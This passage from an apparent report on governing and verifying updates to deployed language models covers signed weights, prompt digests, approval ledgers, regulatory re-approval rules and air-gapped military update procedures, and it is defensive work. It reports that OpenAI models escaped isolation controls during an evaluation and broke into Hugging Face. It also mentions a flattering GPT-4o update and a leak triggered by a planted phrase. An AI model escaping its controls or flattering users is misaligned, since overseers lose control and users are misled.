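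The pattern of a change can sometimes suggest its cause. At one endpoint run by Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues took as a sign of a superficial change to the tokenizer. They also asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

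The supplier's own records could settle the question much more easily. By comparing digests, Su and colleagues traced a mismatch directly to the system prompt. An outside test is still useful because it doesn't depend on the supplier's honesty. A contract could require the supplier to produce its change records whenever a customer's test raises an alarm.

### Grok and the unapproved prompt

The published incidents involve different kinds of failure, and which records would have helped depends on the kind. Someone can change a system without approval, an approved change can turn out to behave badly, or faulty software around the model can produce bad answers while the approved weights stay in place.

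xAI's chatbot Grok provides the clearest examples of unapproved changes. In 2025, users of Grok on the social network X received answers shaped by a modified system prompt on three occasions. According to Chauvin and colleagues, who cite posts by xAI and one of its founders, the company blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third. After an incident in May, xAI said that the change had bypassed its review process, and promised to publish Grok's prompts.

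Signing the weights would have made no difference, because the weights did not change. Requiring two authorized people to sign each prompt before the servers accepted it could have prevented both incidents that xAI blamed on employees, unless the employee had a willing colleague or access to a second key. An append-only log would have recorded which key approved each prompt and when, but it could not have prevented the incidents. Comparing the running prompt's digest with the approved one would have revealed the change immediately.

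Publishing the prompts is a weaker measure because outsiders can read what xAI says it uses but can't confirm that the live service uses the same text. They would need something like the attested prompt digests in Meta's WhatsApp service to confirm that.

If the bad update went through the normal process, its digests would have matched the approved ones and the approval would have been genuine. Better tests before release might have stopped it, but stricter control of signing keys would not have.

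The outside tests would probably have missed all three incidents. These tests are run on models through developers' interfaces, while the modified prompts affected people using Grok on X.

### GPT-4o and the approved update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more likely to flatter users and agree with them. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April. In an account published in early May, OpenAI said its usual evaluations had looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Its release checks included no specific test for flattery.

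Every signature and digest could have been correct. A ledger would have contained favorable test reports and a valid approval, because the people authorized to release the update had decided to release it. The signatures and digests therefore did not affect whether the update went out, although the company did need to know exactly which version to restore.

A required test for flattery might have prevented the release. So might a rule that the approver must answer testers' reservations in writing before signing, because a remark that a model feels slightly off is easy to overrule when all the test results look good. Koch's rule that a single failed result blocks a release would have helped only if someone had already defined flattery as a failure.

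Choosing when to update would also have protected customers. An organization that waited a week before adopting any new release would never have installed this one, since OpenAI started withdrawing it after three days. People using ChatGPT directly could not delay the update.

### Anthropic and the faulty servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. The company attributes all of them to infrastructure and says it never lowers model quality because of demand or server load.

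The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server.

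On 25 August, engineers introduced a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that rarely belong in a reply, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The last fault appeared after engineers removed an old workaround. In December 2024, they had noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and they added the workaround to prevent this. The problem arose because some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable. On 26 August 2025, the engineers deployed code that fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also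 been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results, so a prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems appeared, and the symptoms differed between hardware platforms. User complaints eventually prompted the investigation. Anthropic's public status record, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

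Digests of the weights would not have revealed any of the faults, because none of them altered the weights. Digests of the inference software and its settings would have changed on 25 and 26 August. A customer whose approved configuration included those digests would have received a warning if Anthropic had disclosed the new values. The warning would have shown only that the configuration had changed, not that it was faulty, and Anthropic's own engineers had approved the change because they believed it was an improvement.

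The routing error would have escaped even this check, since each group of servers could have been running the software intended for it. To reveal the error, Anthropic would have needed a record of the server configuration used for each reply. A customer could then have noticed that requests with short inputs were going to servers meant for long ones.

A dated log of all changes would mainly have shortened the investigation. Anthropic says it had no clear way to connect the complaints to its recent changes. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, its staff did not immediately link them to the load-balancing change made that day. But even a good log would not have stopped the engineers from removing the December workaround, because they knew what it was for and wrongly believed they no longer needed it.

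The faults would also have been hard to detect through black-box monitoring. Anthropic did not offer log probabilities when Cai and colleagues compared providers in March 2025. When the routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a check with 15 border-input requests would have had only about an 11% chance of reaching a misconfigured server, assuming that each request was routed independently. In their live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues counted only changes that lasted at least four days, which would exclude brief or intermittent faults.

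Anthropic is in a much better position to run such checks than its customers. It has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, added a test for unexpected characters before deployment, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. Because it holds the model's weights, it could also recompute a sample of replies to test both the token probabilities and the step that chooses each token.

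### Hugging Face and the integrity of hosted models

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the controls meant to isolate them during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges. Many organizations download models from Hugging Face, so an intruder who could replace files there might reach all of them.

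Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). It also said that the company had verified its own container images and published software packages as clean. The statement about models is weaker than the one about software, because finding no evidence of tampering depends on how thoroughly someone looked. Hugging Face was still assessing whether the breach had affected customers' data. The disclosure establishes unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but not a change to any hosted model.

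Model signatures would not have prevented the break-in, which began with a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's processing software.

However, if publishers had signed the models with keys kept outside Hugging Face, customers could have used the signatures to check them without relying on the company's investigation.

For unsigned models, a customer who had recorded the digests before July could download the files again and check them against those digests. Someone who first downloaded a model after the breach would need to get the earlier digests from the publisher or another user.

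## Rules on when an update needs fresh approval

Digests recorded at approval let an organization detect changes to a system, but someone still has to decide whether the old approval applies. Requiring fresh approval for every edit would make staff wait for a signature to correct a spelling mistake in a prompt, but requiring it only for new weights would have let all three of Grok's prompt changes go out unreviewed.

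Official rules differ on when an update needs fresh approval. Suppose a company supplies a hospital with a language model that ranks emergency calls by urgency. The company wants to release an update that keeps the same weights but uses a new system prompt that gives breathing problems higher priority, and a document index refreshed with this month's clinical guidelines.

### Changes that FDA authorizes in advance

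The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A manufacturer normally needs new FDA authorization before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Congress created an exception in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change consistent with a *predetermined change control plan* that FDA has already approved or cleared.

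In its December 2024 guidance on plans for AI devices, FDA asked for three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the manufacturer expects to make it, and whether software or a person will carry it out.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It also sets the results that a new version must achieve.
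- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

In the current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), FDA asks for the same content. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance also contains a flowchart for putting a plan into practice.

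FDA authorizes a numbered version of the plan together with the device. A later change is covered if the plan describes it and the manufacturer follows the protocol. If a new version misses the required test score, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. FDA warns that departing from a plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

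If FDA regulated the call-ranking system, its plan could allow a monthly index refresh from a named publisher if the updated system still put 98% of the critical calls in a fixed test set into the top category. The new prompt is harder to plan for because FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. "Improve the prompt" would be too vague, but "raise the priority of breathing problems" might be specific enough. A prompt that also told the model to recommend drug doses would probably change the device's intended use, which a plan cannot authorize.

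Some changes are too small to need a submission, so the manufacturer only has to record them in its quality system. But changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission.

The law also limits gradual drift. Manufacturers often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. If the earlier device has been changed under a plan, they must compare against the version FDA originally authorized, unless FDA has cleared the changed version in a later submission. Without this rule, a series of small planned changes could add up to a new baseline that FDA had never examined as a whole.

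### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* before anyone puts a high-risk system into use. The assessment checks the system against requirements for data quality, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity, among others. The Act lists software that evaluates emergency calls as high-risk.

The system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider (the company responsible for the system) did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications under Article 43.

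This resembles the FDA's approach, but with much less outside control. For most uses on the high-risk list, including emergency calls, the provider does the assessment itself. No regulator has to agree in advance to the list of planned changes.

In the example, the monthly index refresh would probably not count as a substantial modification if the provider had planned it in the first assessment. If the new prompt was unplanned, the provider would have to work out whether it affects compliance. A prompt that changes the ranking of calls can affect accuracy, so the provider can't assume compliance without testing.

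The provider would therefore have to rerun its accuracy tests before deciding. If the hospital's own staff rewrote the prompt and the change was substantial, the hospital would take on the provider's legal duties.

The Act relies mainly on records. A high-risk system must log events automatically, and the provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The technical documentation must describe the system's version and the changes made over its lifetime, and the provider must keep it for ten years. Test reports must be "dated and signed by the responsible persons", but the signature need not be cryptographic or include the digests of the tested files. The Act also requires protection against tampering but does not prescribe digests or signed models.

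These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency calls, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### Who becomes the provider of a modified model

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which companies adapt for many uses. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on these rules, including on when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one.

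CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, it does if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers will exceed this threshold only in exceptional circumstances.

The threshold is very high. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a company retraining all its weights would need more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would use one fifty-thousandth as many.

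According to Freshfields, a modifier who can't estimate how much computation went into the original model should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* presents these fallback figures as the general threshold, which could mislead a company that knows how much computation the original took. The same overview says that a new provider's duties normally cover only the modification, but that anyone whose changes to a systemic-risk model exceed the threshold takes on all the duties for such models.

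By contrast, later training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out. A supplier can therefore replace every weight and legally still have the same model, so a customer can't treat that status as evidence that the weights are unchanged.

The hospital's update involves no training, so nobody becomes the provider of a new model. Computation is a poor guide to risk in this case, because Su and colleagues' harmful prompt also required no training. The rules on substantial modification have to cover such changes.

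### Authorization to operate

US government agencies need an *authorization to operate* for their information systems. Under NIST's risk management framework, a senior official reviews the security plan, the results of an independent or internal assessment, and a list of unresolved weaknesses before formally accepting the remaining risk. The authorization covers a whole system, and a model may be only one component of it.

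Staff analyze how each proposed change would affect security. A change is significant if it is likely to substantively affect the system's security or privacy, and a significant change can lead the authorizing official to review the authorization. NIST's examples include a new operating system and new types of information, but these count as significant only when they meet that definition.

If the hospital belonged to the Defense Department, refreshing the index with public guidelines would probably count as routine. Adding patients' records might not, because it would introduce a new type of information. The new prompt could pass without a fresh authorization even if it made the rankings worse, because authorization is mainly about security and privacy. A separate medical approval would have to cover whether the model ranks calls correctly.

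With *continuous authorization*, the official approves a way of working instead of reviewing the system every few years. A Defense Department memorandum of February 2022 sets the main conditions: the team must continuously monitor its security controls, actively defend the system against attacks, and use an approved development process. An update that passes the process's checks can go out without another signature from the official, which is much faster but makes the quality of the automated checks critical. A process that scans the new prompt for passwords but never tests the rankings would approve a dangerous prompt within minutes.

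NIST's standard controls for high-impact systems include cryptographic checks of software before installation. Agencies have to decide which components the checks cover, so the checks protect model weights and prompts only if the agency lists them.

### Joint guidance on AI data

The most explicit official support for signatures and ledgers is in *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It is advice and sets no approval procedure. The agencies recommend digests to detect altered data, and signatures that can withstand quantum computers. They also recommend that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision, that a signed, append-only ledger record changes to the data, and that a training run stop if the database fails its certificate check.

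NSA and its partners also consider verification and validation necessary "each time new data or user feedback is introduced into the model". It's unclear whether this includes updates to a retrieval index, which the model consults without changing its weights. The guidance covers data used to operate AI systems as well as to train them, so a cautious hospital would include these updates. If the index changes every hour, only automated tests could check every update.

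The same agencies tell operators to update models regularly, because the data a system receives drifts from the data used to train it. They suggest that gradual changes in performance usually point to drift and abrupt ones to an attack. A legitimate update can also cause an abrupt change, so staff need a dated record of updates to distinguish its effects from those of an attack.

Private auditors have begun to ask for similar evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to verify that weights, checkpoints and metadata are signed, version-controlled and validated before deployment. It also calls for independent assessments at least once a year, with further audits after significant changes such as retraining. The guidelines come from an industry group and have no legal force of their own.

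### Section 1533 of the 2026 defense act

Congress has ordered the Defense Department to develop a common way of assessing AI models. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) reproduces the text enacted on 18 December 2025. It sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the department must do |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up a team under its chief digital and AI officer |
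| 1 January 2027 | Name the organizations that will lead on AI in each functional area |
| 1 June 2027 | Complete the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems with it |

The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and documentation of how developers made each model. The section does not mention digests, cryptographic signatures or ledgers. It also does not state which updates would require a new assessment, but the framework must set "time periods for validating" models, which could lead to a rule on repeat testing.

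To count as "major," a system must have at least 500 users a year, support military operations or the department's other functions, and be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. A call-ranking system used in one military hospital might have too few users to qualify, but one used across a network of hospitals easily could.

The public record does not make clear whether the department met the first deadline. The law requires a briefing to congressional committees within 30 days of each step, but not a public announcement. A neighboring provision, described in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, covers security policy for AI and required a report on threats and protective measures by 31 August 2026. Congress is still adding to these rules. According to LawAI, drafts of the 2027 defense act include provisions on buying AI.

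### The same update under each rule

| Rule | Does the hospital's update need fresh approval? | What evidence does the rule call for? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | No, if the plan describes both changes and they pass its tests | Records of changes, tests and approvals |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A planned index refresh does not; an unplanned prompt does if it affects compliance or purpose | Logs, technical documentation and test reports signed by people |
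| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | No, because there is no new training | An estimate of computation |
| Authorization to operate | Only if the change is significant for security or privacy | Security records, plus cryptographic software checks on high-impact systems |
| Continuous authorization | No, if the update passes the approved process | Monitoring records; the process determines the method |
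| Joint data guidance | It sets no approval rule, but advises validation when new data enters the model | Digests, signatures and an append-only ledger, all recommended |
| Section 1533 | Undecided until the department writes the framework | Documentation and testing, with the method left open |

An organization can satisfy most of these rules with accurate records and no model signing at all.

### Strict approval and slow fixes

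The first argument for strict re-approval is that people are bad at predicting the effects of small changes. OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users and the prompt altered by Su and colleagues both passed the usual tests. A plan written in advance has a similar weakness, because it sets the tests before anyone has seen the new version. A fresh reviewer might think of a question that the plan missed.

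The supplier also has an interest in calling its changes minor. Under the EU rules and FDA's plans, the company that wants to release an update first judges whether the update needs approval, and regulators may learn of a mistake only after harm occurs.

The argument against requiring fresh approval is that a known flaw stays unfixed during the review. The FDA aims to decide on ordinary premarket notifications within 90 days, and on special ones, which cover well-understood changes to a manufacturer's own device, within 30. The clock stops while the manufacturer answers questions, so the wait can be longer. 18F, a former technology team in the US General Services Administration, reported in 2018 that it had cut its process for authorization to operate from six months to 30 days. These figures don't cover updates to generative models, for which good data seems to be missing.

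Meta releases base images weekly, so a customer who insisted on even a 30-day review would always be about four releases behind, running software with flaws that Meta had already fixed.

The 2022 law that created change control plans for medical devices also requires makers of connected devices to fix critical vulnerabilities as soon as possible, outside the normal update cycle. FDA's guidance on software changes exempts a change from a new premarket notification if its only effect on the device is to strengthen cybersecurity. This exemption works well for ordinary patches but less well for language models, because the fix may be a new instruction in the prompt or a round of retraining, and either can alter answers unrelated to the flaw.

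Fixes can also do damage, as Anthropic's did in August 2025. Exempting any fix from all testing, even a security fix, would therefore be a mistake.

Delay is a much stronger objection to sending every change to the same committee than to requiring approval in advance. The hospital could authorize routine index refreshes through a plan with automated tests and require full approval for any change of purpose. For an urgent prompt fix, a medical officer could sign a two-week approval after a short test on critical calls, while the full tests continue. If nobody renewed that approval, the hospital would return to the previous configuration with a temporary filter, or to ranking calls by hand.

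To discourage suppliers from labeling every update routine, the hospital could require them to record each classification and the reason for it before release. An auditor could then run the full tests on a random sample of the updates labeled routine.

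## Updating models in classified and disconnected networks

An urgent fix may take weeks to reach a classified military network, because it has to cross a boundary built to keep unwanted files out and secrets in. A hospital with an internet connection can install the same fix within hours of approving it. The boundary also cuts the military network off from the public logs, fresh metadata and online certificate services that software normally uses to check an update.

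### Impact levels

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, sorts cloud services by *impact level* (IL). The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets the rules in its *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), which bases each level on how sensitive the data is and how much harm would follow if someone disclosed it, altered it or made it unavailable.

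| Level | Data it covers |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and other unclassified data of low sensitivity |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which agencies have to protect under a law or policy |
| IL5 | More sensitive unclassified data, including unclassified national security systems |
| IL6 | Classified information up to secret |
| IL7 | Information above secret, in common usage |

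The last row has no firm official definition. DISA's cloud rules once had a section on services "Beyond Level 6", but DISA removed it to avoid confusion and possible inaccuracy, according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. The 2025 guide notes only that the intelligence agencies offer approved services above secret. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls IL7 "a semi-official term", so outsiders have no published standard for checking a supplier's claim to meet it. The rules also change often. Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026) dates the current edition to December 2025.

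DISA first grants a provisional authorization to a specific cloud service, and then the customer's authorizing official accepts the risk of a specific use by granting an authorization to operate. A service that runs on another company's authorized cloud still needs its own authorization. At IL6, the customer also needs DISA's approval to connect to SIPRNet, the military's secret-level network (STIG Viewer, *For Impact Level 6, the Mission Owner must process connection approval*, 2025). These approvals mainly concern the security of the environment, so IL6 approval is poor evidence of how well a model summarizes a report or which version is running.

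### Cloud regions, air-gapped systems and field devices

People use "classified" and "disconnected" loosely for three quite different arrangements.

| | Classified cloud region | Local air-gapped system | Field device |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Data centers that a cloud company runs for classified work | Machines at one site with no outside connection | A portable computer that connects at times |
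| Who can change the model | The cloud company or the customer, depending on the service | The site | The unit, or whoever runs the network it connects to |
| How an update arrives | The company brings it in once for many customers | Someone sends it across the site's boundary | At the next connection or return to base |
| Main risk | A change the customer did not approve | An old version with known flaws | An old version, or capture of the device |

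The supplier of a classified cloud region still runs it, even though the region is cut off from the internet. The Department of Defense's *Cloud Security Playbook* (2025) makes the cloud company responsible for securing the infrastructure and the customer responsible for the software it hosts there. A unit that loads its own copy of the model weights can therefore apply its own update controls. A unit that calls a model service run by the cloud company has about as much control over updates as a customer of any hosted service, although the data centers are better guarded.

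Public information about all three comes largely from the companies that sell them. Oracle says it has ten cloud regions for the US government, covering levels up to IL6 as well as top secret work (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). Google sells an air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, which is hardware and software for a customer's own premises, and says the system never needs to connect to Google or the internet. ExecutiveBiz reports that the software company BigBear.ai claims its new portable device supports work up to top secret with special access controls.

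BigBear.ai's device also shows why an intermittent connection complicates approval. The operator can use cloud models when the device is connected, but it switches to models stored on the device when the connection drops. The same question may therefore go to a large model in the morning and a much smaller one in the afternoon. Both need approval and testing, and the device should record which one gave each answer.

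### The May 2026 agreements

On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the companies will provide resources to deploy their AI at IL6 and IL7 for "lawful operational use". It does not mention how anyone will test or update the models.

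Breaking Defense reported that at the time of the announcement, some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details, and that the department gave no dates for when the models would be available. Reflection, a startup backed by NVIDIA, had not yet released a model. NVIDIA's agreement centers on its open Nemotron models, which customers can inspect and modify, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Open weights suit a disconnected site well because the site can hold a full copy and check every file.

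In a letter of 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked for the contract terms and for the internal tests the department uses to compare models from different suppliers. She complained that the department had given Congress and the public no meaningful details on either.

Reports differ on which networks hold which models. Edwards wrote in *Cameron Stanley* (2026) in July that GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, already hosted tools from most of these companies at IL6 and IL7. But the same article quotes the department's AI chief as saying it was still "looking at" higher classification levels for the platform. Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) that the department's press releases at the end of August placed Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil at IL5, which is unclassified. The August account is more likely to be right.

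Adding or replacing a model on military networks has taken months. The Pentagon arranged in early February to add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, and users got it on 31 August, after what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, describes as months of security testing. On the classified side, a dispute led the Pentagon to order the removal of Anthropic's Claude within six months. *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, in Scientific American, quotes a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on those networks, as saying it was "simple to swap out the models". But replacements first had to pass security reviews, and staff had to rebuild whatever they had built around the old model. On 10 September, about six months after the order, a senior official said that about 90% of the classified work had moved, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified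 AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

These were changes of supplier, which probably take longer than moving to the same supplier's next release. No agency appears to have published a full account of the steps in a routine model update on a classified network, or how long one takes. The example below therefore combines public tools and standards into one possible procedure.

### Release and inspection outside the network

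Suppose a headquarters runs release 14 on an air-gapped secret system to summarize reports. Release 15 fixes the leak from the earlier example, which is triggered by a certain phrase in a document. The air gap doesn't remove this danger, because the headquarters collects documents from outside and an enemy could plant the phrase in one.

Months before an update, an officer obtains the supplier's root public keys, which authorize all its other keys. The officer compares their digest with one the supplier provides through a second channel, such as a meeting with its staff. If the digests match, the officer installs the keys on the machine that will check updates inside the site. Otherwise, the site cannot safely accept anything from that supplier.

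After the supplier signs and publishes release 15, an intake team downloads it to an unclassified, internet-connected computer. The team checks the signature, the digests and the expiry dates, and compares the root of the supplier's public log with the root that outside witnesses have signed. If any check fails, the release goes no further. After this stage, no one can query the supplier's servers to find out whether release 15 is still current, so the team records the date and the metadata version numbers in a signed *intake statement*.

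The team also has to collect everything the installation will need. A connected server can fetch a missing software library in seconds, but an air-gapped one has to wait for the next transfer. Zarf, an open-source tool for delivering software to disconnected systems, packs programs, settings and a bill of materials into one archive with a list of checksums, which its builder can sign. The team can test the archive on a spare computer with its network cable unplugged. If anything is missing, the team adds it and starts again.

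Inspectors then examine the archive. They can scan the programs for known malware, reject any file that isn't in the signed manifest, and refuse risky formats such as pickle. They can learn little from scanning the weights, which look like random numbers, so a model with a hidden instruction would pass inspection.

Some inspection systems rewrite files as they pass through, which is a sensible way to strip hidden content from documents. Rewriting a model's configuration file, however, would change its digest and break the supplier's signature on the whole folder. Inspection systems should therefore accept or reject model files without altering them. If one file fails, they should reject the whole folder, because removing the file would also break the signature.

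### One-way transfer and offline verification

The archive can cross the boundary on a disc or drive that then stays inside, or through a *data diode*, hardware that physically lets data travel in only one direction. A diode might use a light source on the outside and a light sensor on the inside, with nothing to send a signal back. Connections between networks of different classification levels need official approval, and DISA's *DISN Connection Process Guide* (2020) includes a procedure for them.

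A diode makes it harder to send a terabyte intact, because the receiver can't report that something is missing. Suppose the sender divides the model into a million blocks of one megabyte, and each block has a one-in-a-million chance of getting lost. The chance that every block arrives is:

(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

If the sender transmits everything twice and losses are independent, the chance of losing both copies of a given block is one in a trillion. The chance that any of the million blocks is missing falls to about one in a million. Sending the model twice takes a little over four hours at one gigabit a second. If blocks are still missing, someone inside the network has to tell the sender by phone or in person.

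The verification machine then repeats the intake team's checks offline. It starts from the root keys that the officer installed, follows any key replacements in order, and checks the supplier's signature on the release. It also rejects any version number lower than one it has already accepted. Finally, it computes the digest of every file from the disk it arrived on.

A failed check inside the network needs more thought than one outside, because the same files passed before the transfer. A few damaged blocks are probably a transmission fault, which a second transfer should fix. If the same file fails again in the same way, either the inspection system is rewriting it or someone is replacing it along the route. The site should then reject the release and keep the failed copy for investigators. The staff who run the transfer should not investigate, because they are among the suspects.

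### Testing and approval inside

Staff at the site now know they have the supplier's release 15, but not whether it works well on their own documents. The supplier's test scores may come from different hardware and a different prompt. The supplier can include a hundred prompts with the token probabilities the model should give, so that staff can check the installation against them. Large differences would suggest a wrong setting or driver, which engineers should fix before anyone judges the model's quality.

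Testers then run both releases on the same classified reports. Suppose they check 400 summaries from each. On most reports, either both releases make a serious mistake or neither does, so these results don't help to compare them. Release 14 alone makes a serious mistake on 6 reports, and release 15 alone does on 18. If the releases were equally good, each of these 24 mistakes would be equally likely to come from either one, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen only about 2% of the time. Release 15 is probably worse on these reports, even though it fixes the leak.

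Classified test questions have an advantage over public ones because a supplier that has never seen them can't train its model to pass them. But nobody outside can check whether the questions are any good.

If release 15 fails, the site stays on release 14 and adds a filter for the dangerous phrase. If it passes, the responsible official signs a *counter-signature*, a local approval on top of the supplier's signature. The signed statement contains:

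- the digest of the supplier's manifest;
- the digests of the site's own prompt, filters and settings, and the process allowed to build its document index;
- the digests of the test report and the intake statement;
- the permitted use, and the date on which the approval ends.

The servers load a model only if both signatures are valid. The supplier's signature prevents the site's staff from substituting their own model under the same name, and the site's signature prevents the supplier's release from running before anyone has approved it. If an administrator tries to load release 15 before the site has signed it, the server returns an error.

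The protection depends on keeping the approval key away from the people who load the models. A large headquarters can easily have different people approve and load updates, but an outpost with five staff may not be able to. A higher command could instead sign for the outpost and send the approval with the update.

### Loading release 15 and keeping release 14

The approval goes into the site's ledger before any server acts on it. Then one server out of, say, eight loads release 15, checking every digest as it loads. If the release fails to load or users report serious mistakes, the server returns to release 14, whose approval is still valid. Palantir says its Apollo software can stage releases this way across many separate environments, including disconnected ones.

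An air-gapped site has few users, so rare faults take a long time to appear. Two hundred analysts making 20 requests each per day produce 4,000 requests, and only 500 of these reach the one server with release 15. An error that occurs once in 10,000 requests would appear there about every 20 days. Waiting would leave the other seven servers with a known leak, so headquarters would probably update them after a few days and keep watching for faults.

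Users also need to hear about the change. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American she worries that people will check for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. A one-page list of the errors that testers found in release 15 would help more than a notice that it has arrived.

A second ledger entry records which servers loaded release 15 and when. If the ledger can't accept entries, the rollout should stop, since a gap in the record would be hard to explain later. The ledger is private because the prompts, uses and test results are classified. It can still have witnesses, but they have to be cleared insiders, such as staff from an inspector's office. On each visit, the inspector could copy the ledger's current root, usually written as 64 characters, and ask for a consistency proof against the root from the last visit.

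The site then keeps all of release 14, including its prompt, document index, inference software and metadata. Investigators may need the old system to find out why it gave a particular answer, and a terabyte of storage is cheap compared with the processors that run the model. Staff should check the stored files' digests every few months and order a new copy quickly if they find damage, because the supplier may stop offering the release. Release 14's ordinary approval should end soon after the rollout, and anyone who restores it later should also have to turn on the filter.

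### Expiry dates and late withdrawals

If a supplier's timestamp lasts two days and inspection takes three, every update will have expired by the time it reaches an air-gapped site, and a standard client would reject it.

A disconnected site can run its own small update repository, with its own timestamp key, instead of ignoring expiry dates and losing the protection they provide. The intake statement provides evidence that release 15 was current on a certain day, and the site's timestamp might then be valid for 45 days. If nothing new arrives in that time, the servers raise an alarm. The site has to trust the intake team, which could hide release 16 by never mentioning it. Having two teams report separately would make this harder.

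The site also needs a clock with the correct date. Ordinary drift is harmless, since a typical quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million is off by about ten minutes after a year, but dead batteries and tampering can shift a clock by years. The verification machine can store the latest date in any signed statement it has accepted and stop working if its clock shows an earlier one. This prevents anyone from turning the clock back past the last transfer, but turning it forward would still make everything expire, so expiry should trigger a warning and not a shutdown.

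Checking version numbers does not require a clock. Short-lived Sigstore certificates also work offline, as long as the transparency log's public key has reached the site in advance.

Delays in withdrawal notices are the more serious weakness. Suppose transfers happen every 30 days and inspection takes 3 days. If a supplier withdraws a release at a random moment, the notice waits an average of 15 days for the next transfer and takes an average of 18 days to reach the site. In the worst case it takes 33 days.

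A withdrawal notice is small enough to send separately from the next model. A courier could bring notices on a disc every day, or they could cross a data diode that is too slow for model weights. Holding each new release for a week or two before installing it can then give the site time to learn of a stolen key. The wait doesn't help if the notice and the next release arrive on the same monthly disc. Waiting also delays security fixes, so the official should be able to shorten the wait for urgent ones.

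### Logs and attestation without a connection

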